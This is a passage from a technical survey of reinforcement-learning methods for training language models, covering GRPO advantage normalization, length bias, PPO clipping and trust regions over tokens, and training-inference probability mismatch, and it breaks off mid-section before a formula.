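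Learning-rate decay shrinks the updates towards the end of training. The MuJoCo code lowers the rate linearly from 0.0003 to zero. Decay helped on four of the five tasks in the large study, but the gain was substantial only on Ant, at 15%. The GPT-2 code also lowers the rate to zero.

The most important initialization detail in continuous control has no direct counterpart in language-model training, because the policy starts from pretrained weights and only the new output layers need initial values. OpenAI's GPT-2 code set the value network's output layer to zero, so the network initially predicted zero everywhere. Others copied the whole value network from the reward model, which led to the biased advantages that Yuan and colleagues later found in long chains of thought. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* also copied the reward model, but trained the value network for a while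 before starting PPO. Yuan and colleagues presented value pretraining as a remedy two years later.

### What the reproductions found sensitive

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by nearly zero. OpenAI's PPO code set ε to $10^{-5}$. The value of ε made no difference in the robot study, but the way the software applied ε mattered in the GPT-2 reproduction.

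OpenAI had used TensorFlow, while Hugging Face used PyTorch, and the two programs add ε at different points in the calculation. At training step $t$, PyTorch's ε has the same effect as a TensorFlow ε of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t},$$

where $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this is about 30 times smaller than ε at the first step. PyTorch therefore makes larger early updates to parameters with small gradients.

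| After the first two epochs | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence caused by the updates | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

The smallest GPT-2 model performed about the same with either formula. With the largest, GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused the divergence from the original model to spike, reaching 17.5 in one run.

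Other problems came from steps that have no equivalent in robot control. A program that samples text at a temperature other than 1 divides the logits by that temperature, and it has to do the same when it computes log-probabilities for training. In an informal test without the second division, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so the ratios are not 1 even before the first update. They also warn against padding short texts with the end-of-text token, because training ignores padding and the model would never learn to stop.

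### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO normalizes advantages within the group of responses to each prompt. The following advantages are for eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Number correct | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

(Some programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the variance, which turns 2.65 into 2.47.)

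Subtracting the mean already gives rare successes more weight. In a group of eight answers, a lone correct answer gets 0.875 and each of two correct answers gets 0.75, a ratio of 1.17. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that ratio to 1.53, and a lone failure on an easy problem gets the same extra weight.

This changes what training maximizes. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average gradient without the division is $\nabla p$ (for large groups). The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives

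$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of $p$. One percentage point of improvement therefore counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

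Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and point out that normalizing over a whole batch, the usual method in control, doesn't cause it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says very easy and very hard prompts have larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of their rare responses. With one correct answer in eight, the average size of an advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the figures would be 0.22 and 0.5, so the division gives hard prompts more relative weight, but still less than evenly split ones.

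If a group of eight responses includes rewards of both 0 and 1, its standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 2 to 3. With 64 responses, the factor can be as high as 8. This gives some support to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which argues that the division is often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

The same paper rejects dividing by the standard deviation for graded rewards, where the standard deviation can be close to zero. With this division, rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. When the researchers replaced the division with a fixed multiplier, rewards rose faster and peaked higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) adds that if the differences within a group are mostly measurement noise, the division turns this noise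 into full-sized advantages.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) keeps normalization but computes it over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more, so all prompts share one divisor, as in continuous control. A group whose rewards barely differ therefore has small advantages, whereas GRPO gives every group with unequal rewards the same sum of squared advantages.

Other work from 2026 found further side effects:

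- *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when one model trained on several tasks, the advantages were roughly symmetric for physics but heavily skewed for instruction following, with a few large positive values among many small negative ones.
- *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a bonus for diverse answers that should make the policy settle on a mix of two answers. In groups of four, the division moved the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended up at 0.695.
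- *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only mixed groups, since the others provide no signal. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of about 15%, so the baseline is too high. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Averaging over responses or over tokens

A training program has to average the losses of many tokens into one number. The MuJoCo code shuffled individual time steps into minibatches, so each step had equal weight. The original GRPO averages first over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. The table compares GRPO's method with two alternatives for a batch of one 100-token response and one 1,000-token response.

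| Method | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Long response's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response (GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 91% |
| Divide by a constant, here 2 × 4,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 91% |

Dividing a response's loss by its length has the same effect on the gradient as dividing its advantage by its length. Suppose a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response are both wrong, and each has an advantage of −0.5. Their effective advantages are −0.005 and −0.0005. Training makes both less likely, but it penalizes each token of the short one ten times as much, so the model's wrong answers tend to become longer. If both are correct, each token of the short one gets a larger boost, so correct answers tend to become shorter.

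Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source PPO programs, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code. In pretraining, every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length only divides by a constant.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") corrects GRPO by removing the division by each response's length and the division by the standard deviation. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but gives all tokens equal weight by dividing by the total number of tokens. Each token's weight therefore still depends on how long the other responses are. Dr. GRPO instead uses a fixed divisor, such as the maximum response length.

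In the main test of Dr. GRPO, Liu's team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the main benefit was using fewer tokens. The experiment changed both divisions at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, although the length results fit the explanation based on length.

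The researchers also argue that the bias may explain part of the growth in response length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which many people had taken as a sign of improving reasoning. It can't explain all such growth, since responses also grew longer under Dr. GRPO.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct ones, which is consistent with the length bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, and finds the same accuracy trends with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In VAPO's ablation, weighting all tokens equally gave better results, but VAPO used PPO with a value network and much longer responses.

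## PPO clipping when actions are tokens

After estimating advantages, PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch and clips the probability ratios to limit how far the policy moves. The ratio indicates that distance fairly well when the action is a torque, but when actions are tokens, two changes that move the ratio about equally far from 1 can differ a thousandfold in the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

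### From a constraint to a clip

TRPO, PPO's predecessor, states the limit as a constraint. Each update solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))\big]\le\delta.$$

In theory, the objective minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state is a lower bound on the new policy's performance, so raising that bound can't make the policy worse. TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint on the average divergence because no single penalty weight works well on every task, or even throughout one task. It approximates the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic, then solves the resulting problem with the conjugate gradient method. TRPO is complicated and doesn't work with dropout or with a policy and value network that share parameters.

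PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With ε = 0.2, there are four cases:

| | Ratio within the limit | Ratio past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | up to 1.2: the gradient makes the action more likely | above 1.2: no gradient |
| Negative advantage | down to 0.8: the gradient makes the action less likely | below 0.8: no gradient |

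Clipping limits the ratio in only one direction, upward when the advantage is positive and downward when it is negative. If a good action's ratio has fallen to 0.5, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. An action whose ratio passes the limit stops contributing to the gradient, but updates for other actions can still move its ratio further because they change the same network.

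In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested this objective on seven MuJoCo tasks, with a million time steps and three random seeds for each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
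| Fixed KL penalty, best of four weights | 0.72 |

The adaptive penalty's weight doubles when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. The score without any limit is negative because the HalfCheetah policy ended up far worse than a random one.

This is strong evidence for having some limit and much weaker evidence for clipping in particular. Clipping scored 0.08 higher than the adaptive penalty, which is less than the drop in its own score when ε goes from 0.2 to 0.3. Engstrom and colleagues later found that PPO without clipping but with well-tuned code did nearly as well on two of three tasks, which supports the same conclusion.

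### Why the ratio suited torques

Suppose a policy draws a torque from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and an update shifts the mean up by 0.2σ. For a torque $x$ standard deviations above the old mean, the ratio is

$$\rho=e^{0.2x-0.02}.$$

This gives a probability ratio of 1.20 at one standard deviation above the mean and 0.80 at one below, which are PPO's limits for ε = 0.2. About two thirds of sampled torques fall between those points. The KL divergence is $0.2^2/2=0.02$. These numbers don't depend on the mean or on σ, so the same ε allows roughly the same policy change in every state and at every joint. In the first update on the one-legged Hopper, Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective peaked at a policy with a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old one.

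The ratio of a single sample is still a noisy measure. After the same shift, a torque three standard deviations above the mean has a ratio of 1.79, but only about one sample in 740 is at least that high.

### The same limits on tokens

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that clipping fails on large vocabularies because the ratio depends so heavily on how likely the token was to begin with. They measure policy change with total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. It is related to the ratio by

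$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\rho_t-1|\,\big].$$

PPO therefore applies its limit to a single sample of a quantity that measures the distance between the old and new policies only when averaged over many samples. The table compares the torque example with three token changes, assuming all other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

| Change | Ratio | Probability moved | KL divergence | Effect with ε = 0.2 |
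|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque mean shifts by 0.2σ (sample at +1σ) | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | at the limit |
| Token rises from 0.01 to 0.012 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | at the limit |
| Token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.009 | far past the limit |
| Token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | within the limits |

Clipping can hold back a useful but unlikely token. At 20% per batch, raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 13 batches, even if every batch contains the token and raises its probability by the full amount. Clipping has the opposite problem with likely tokens, because a token that was almost certain can lose a fifth of its probability before clipping takes effect. The upper limit never applies to tokens with a probability above about 0.83, since a 20% increase would take them past 1.

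Measurements from training confirm that clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens. In *DAPO* (2025), the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues list the tokens clipped most often while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and conclude that many of them, such as digits, "Wait" and "Since", are important for reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma, and they don't adjust for how common each token is, so they are weak evidence that clipping disproportionately affects important words.

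### Raising the upper limit

The simplest fix, which DAPO calls Clip-Higher, replaces ε with a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.28. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch, and reaching 0.1 takes about 10 batches instead of 13. DAPO leaves the lower limit alone on the grounds that loosening it would let training push tokens to zero probability. The main purpose of Clip-Higher was to stop a fall in entropy.

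Qwen2.5-32B scored 36% on AIME 2024 when trained without Clip-Higher and 38% with it. The test has only 30 problems. The scores also come from a table in which each row adds one technique to the row before, so the comparison doesn't test Clip-Higher on its own. VAPO scored 14 points lower without its changed clipping range, but it uses a very different training recipe.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *BandPO*. They trained four models with GRPO, changing only the clipping limits, and repeated each experiment three times. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, Clip-Higher improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on three models and lowered it by 0.7 points on the fourth. Clip-Higher is still a common starting point. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, builds its method on DAPO's limits.

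An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that the upper limit may not be the main problem. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Higher and removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. Training may therefore also need to lower the probability of unlikely tokens quickly when they lead to wrong answers. The experiment used one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

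### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to having a ratio for each token at all. An importance weight corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution only when it is averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample from each next-token distribution. They argue that the resulting noise accumulates over long responses. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, their method (GSPO) gives the response a single ratio,

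$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the root, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly, and long responses would need wider limits than short ones. When $s$ passes a limit in the direction the advantage favours, the entire response drops out of the gradient.

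The limits have to be tiny, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, because upward and downward changes largely cancel in the average. The upper limit lets a 1,000-token response become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. In the 1,000-token response, one token becoming 50% more likely would reach the limit if every other token stayed the same.

The Qwen team at Alibaba developed GSPO while training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single gradient update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response, and token ratios fluctuated so much that GRPO failed to converge. The team had earlier solved this by recording which experts the old policy used and forcing the new policy to use them too, but GSPO trained stably without this step.

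In the main comparison, GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same compute. GRPO had tuned clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.27 and still used the recorded experts. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens yet learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise. The paper presents these results only as curves, from one model.

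The argument about importance sampling doesn't fully justify taking the root, because $s$ is then no longer the correct importance weight for a response. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of GSPO on the same kind of model. One multiplies the gradient by $s$, and the other uses $s$ only to decide which responses to drop. Their learning curves mostly overlap. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it suggests that GSPO works because it filters out whole responses, and that the weighting contributes little.

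Keeping or dropping a response as a unit also ignores differences within it, which is the main criticism in *HISPO* (2026). Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that lets advantages differ between tokens, but the tokens all share the same ratio. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses methods such as SAPO, which gradually reduces the influence of large ratios instead of cutting it off. GSPO is still in use, and *ACLArena* (2026) describes training agents with it at every stage.

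### Clipping the weight but keeping the gradient

CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, starts from the same complaint as DAPO: PPO ignores unlikely tokens just when they matter. It caps each token's weight instead of discarding the token. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\min(\rho_t,C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

with the capped ratio treated as a constant. In PPO, a good token with a ratio of 100 contributes nothing. In CISPO, with $C=3$, it contributes with a weight of 3. The cap reduces noise, but no token ever stops moving, so the method has no trust region.

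Qi and colleagues tested whether this is safe by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm ought to reach 100% accuracy on these problems, but both CISPO and an uncapped version collapsed, despite the very low learning rates usual for language models. In larger experiments, CISPO collapsed in one setting with a 30-billion-parameter model and was unstable in some others. The researchers used their own implementations of a competing method, so their results may not reflect what MiniMax achieved with it.

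The small model also let them look for the cause of the collapse. In the uncapped version, they blocked updates only for tokens in wrong responses, and only once a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This prevented the collapse, although it blocked at most 0.5% of updates. PPO's ordinary lower limit would have blocked these updates too, because a token that has lost 0.5 of probability has a ratio of at most 0.5. The result therefore supports having a limit, but it doesn't show that PPO's limit is too loose.

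### Back to explicit trust regions

TRPO's constraint on divergence required a lot of computation in 2015 and seems to require even more for language models, whose vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens. But nearly all the probability at any position lies on a handful of tokens, and several researchers have used this to bring back explicit limits on divergence.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, apply a KL limit at every token position. If the new distribution $\tilde\pi$ is within the limit, they leave it alone. Otherwise they replace it with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit, which has the form

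$$\pi\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}+\log\tilde\pi}{\eta+1}\right).$$

The method blends the old and new distributions, using a one-dimensional search to find the blending parameter η that places the result exactly at the limit. The training objective then uses the blended probabilities in the ratio. The gradient passes through the blending step, so a token outside the limit still contributes to learning, unlike in PPO. A further term pulls the network's actual output towards the blend. To save memory, the program stores at most 64 tokens per position, of which 5 to 10 usually hold 99.999% of the probability.

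The main TROLL experiment is a well-controlled test of clipping. It replaces the clip with TROLL in five training methods and trains two models. The table shows the percentage of held-out mathematics problems solved.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, clip | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clip | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 38.9 |
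| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 32.4 | 35.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 32.3 | 38.0 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 9.3 | 39.0 |

TROLL did better in every one of these comparisons, and in most of them changing the limit mattered more than changing the method. The gains were less consistent on a wider collection of mathematics tests, where Dr. GRPO with Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with TROLL. GSPO's failures contrast with the stability that its inventors reported. Its limits are so narrow that a difference in settings might explain the failures, but the runs do show that GSPO isn't stable everywhere. Becker and colleagues tested only dense models with up to 14 billion parameters, not the mixture-of-experts models for which GSPO was designed.

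Qi and colleagues make a smaller change with DPPO. It keeps PPO's rule of ignoring updates that push a token further past a limit, but applies the limit to a divergence instead of the ratio. The simplest version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which takes almost no computation. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did no better.

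Li and colleagues keep the clip but calculate separate limits for each token. They choose a radius δ for the trust region, then find the largest and smallest ratios that any distribution inside it could give the sampled token. They prove that, in these extreme cases, the probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same factor, so the problem reduces to one equation in one unknown. For total variation, a token's probability $p$ can rise to $p+\delta$ or fall to $p-\delta$, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to DPPO's two-option rule. The KL versions are also equivalent, and both groups chose a KL radius of 0.05.

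| Rule | A token at 0.01 can rise to | A token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.79 |
| DAPO, 0.2 and 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.79 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence, δ = 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The total-variation rule with δ = 0.2 allows the drop from 0.99 to 0.80 that illustrates the danger of PPO's clip. When a token's probability falls, the rule is never stricter than PPO, because a 20% relative drop can't exceed 0.2 in absolute probability. Qi and colleagues used this setting in four of their five larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and more steadily than GRPO with Clip-Higher in all five. The gains in the four total-variation experiments must therefore come mostly from looser limits on unlikely tokens, and hardly at all from tighter limits on likely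 ones.

BandPO's experiments suggest that tighter limits on likely tokens also help a little. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on three mathematics competitions with 32 attempts per problem. "Relaxed" means that likely tokens kept Clip-Higher's looser limit.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO | BandPO, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
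| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

BandPO's lead over Clip-Higher ranges from 0.8 to 3.1 points and depends partly on the radius. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored slightly below Clip-Higher with a radius of 0.03 or 0.10. The comparison may favour BandPO somewhat, because several radii were tried while Clip-Higher's limits stayed fixed at 0.2 and 0.28. It also covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

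None of these methods restores TRPO's theoretical guarantee in practice. The original bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at γ = 1. Qi and colleagues derive a finite version for responses of $T$ tokens, in which the possible loss of reward is at most

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation at any position. With rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 tokens and a total variation of 0.15, the bound permits a loss of about 45,000. It says something useful only if no position changes by more than about 0.0007. They also prove a bound based on average divergence that grows more slowly with length, but the case for any particular radius still rests on experiments.

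### When each batch serves one update

The clipping limit matters only if the probability ratios move away from 1. They all equal 1 at the first gradient step, so if training takes only one step per batch, clipping does nothing and only the learning rate limits the update. ReMax, which matched or beat PPO, uses each batch once and has no clipping.

Large reasoning runs usually take more steps per batch, because big batches use the hardware well and splitting them gives more updates from the same responses. Zheng and colleagues took 4 steps per batch, Qi and colleagues took 4 to 8, and DAPO used 16. Becker and colleagues found that clipping performed worse as they enlarged the batches, which made later updates rely on older data, while TROLL still performed well. This partly supports the sceptics, since it suggests that the choice of limit matters less when the data are fresh.

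The runs without limits in Qi's stability test collapsed, so a low learning rate alone is evidently not enough to keep training stable, at least with four steps per batch. But none of these papers compares training with and without clipping at one step per batch, so the sceptical view remains plausible for that case.

Even then, the ratios may not be exactly 1. Most systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When Qi and colleagues compared two such programs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ratios of unlikely tokens ranged widely while total variation stayed small. If the ratio uses the generating program's probabilities, PPO can clip some of these tokens at the first step, before the policy has changed.

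## When the sampling policy and the trained policy differ

In the MuJoCo experiments, the same small network produced the torques and was trained on the results. At the first gradient step, the recorded probabilities therefore equaled the network's current ones, and every ratio was 1. For language models, this equality fails in two ways.

The sampling policy and the trained policy can differ because inference software, such as vLLM, and training software, such as PyTorch's FSDP, add up long lists of numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision. Rounding makes the result depend on the order. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that", although the training program assigned higher probabilities to a colon and a line break than to "that".

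The other problem is that responses may be sampled with outdated weights. Waiting for the longest response in every batch leaves hardware idle, so asynchronous systems keep sampling with old weights while training continues. Some systems also pause a long response and resume it after the weights have changed, so a single response can come from several policies.

### How small differences add up

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher than the sampler's for every token, the ratio between their probabilities for a 1,000-token response is $1.001^{1000}\approx2.7$. For 10,000 tokens it is about 22,000.

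In practice the errors partly cancel. Rounding can go either way, and each program's probabilities sum to 1, so overrating one token means underrating others. If the 0.1% errors had independent random signs, they would typically add up to $0.001\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3%, over a 1,000-token response. A small systematic error remains because the sampler slightly oversamples the tokens it overrates. This error is about $\sigma^2/2$ per token for errors of typical size σ, or 0.05% over the whole response.

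The systematic part matters more at low precision. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) sampled from small Qwen3 models with 8-bit weights and found a difference of about 0.02 nats per token. On long responses this added up to 8.9 nats, a probability ratio of about 7,000. But after one of the corrections described below, the remaining bias in the gradient was no larger than its noise, so a large ratio for a whole response isn't necessarily harmful.

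Mixture-of-experts models have larger errors because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts process a token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two programs' logits. In an ordinary dense model the differences stayed close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model most were small too, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs disagreed about experts in more layers. If such a disagreement moves a token's probability from 0.001 in the sampler to 0.9 in the trainer, the ratio is 900. (Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this example with the two probabilities reversed, which would actually give a ratio of about 0.001.)

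### Training with no mismatch

The study behind the "that" example also tested whether software differences alone can ruin training. It compared vLLM with VeXact, a sampling program built for the test, whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. Both runs used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which ruled out old data and clipping as causes. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved at first, then got worse after step 280. Its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

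In another experiment, a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, taking several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it dropped to about 0.4 when the importance ratio used vLLM's recorded probabilities, and eventually to almost zero when the trainer recomputed them. Other random seeds and a Llama model led to the same conclusion.

In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual KL estimates looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Those estimates compare two versions of the trainer's policy, so they don't measure how the trainer differs from the program that generated the text.

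### Capping the correction weight

The standard correction multiplies each token's loss by the weight

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where both programs use the weights that generated the response. Like PPO's token-level ratios, this weight leaves the distribution of prefixes uncorrected. It also adds a lot of noise, since one token with a weight of 900 can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Feng Yao and colleagues applied to this problem in 2025, therefore replaces $k_t$ with $\min(k_t,C)$. Capped weights were already familiar from control research, where distributed systems such as IMPALA (2018) used them for samples from outdated workers.

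Yu and colleagues compared corrections by training three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds each. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop: drop tokens whose weight is outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
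| Seq-MIS: drop whole responses by the product of their weights | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| 16-bit format with finer rounding (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS: cap depends on token probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

TIS gained less than a point over no correction on each model, and its three runs on Qwen1.5-MoE varied widely. Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), did best on all three models, though its lead over IcePop was at most 0.9 points.

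TIS and PPO's clip apply the same limit to every token, although the same numerical disturbance changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token and hardly at all for a nearly certain one. CIS addresses this by setting the cap at $1+2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, so the cap is 3.07 at $p=0.1$ and 1.23 at $p=0.9$. When the researchers instead lowered TIS's fixed cap until it affected about as many tokens as CIS did, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%. Evidently, it matters which tokens a cap affects, not just how many.

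### Changing the software instead

Other methods reduce the difference itself. Training usually uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but coarse rounding, while FP16 has a narrower range and rounds about eight times more finely. Penghui Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that switching to FP16 made reinforcement learning more stable. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the switch raised average accuracy by less than 0.3 points on every model. They measured accuracy after training on easy problems, so their test doesn't rule out a larger benefit for stability in long runs. Finer rounding still can't guarantee that the sampling and training programs choose the same experts.

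Routing replay addresses the case where the inference program and the trainer choose different experts for the same token. In the version Wenhan Ma and colleagues published in 2025, the inference program records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The replay that the Qwen team needed for GRPO dealt with experts changing after an update. Both versions require the system to store and pass on the choices. Replay is not always necessary, since Qi and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model stably without it by limiting the divergence between policies instead of the probability ratio.

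VeXact removes both rounding and routing differences by running the same calculations in the same order in both programs. This is somewhat slower, because inference software normally gains speed by adapting the order to the batch size. According to its developers, DeepSeek-V4 uses faster calculations that don't depend on batch size, so exact agreement may become practical for large models too.

### Moving the centre of the trust region

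PPO uses the old policy for two purposes. It corrects for how the actions were sampled, and it is the centre of the trust region. Hilton and colleagues separated these roles in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021). The behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ generates the data, and a proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ serves as the centre. The objective, known as decoupled PPO, is

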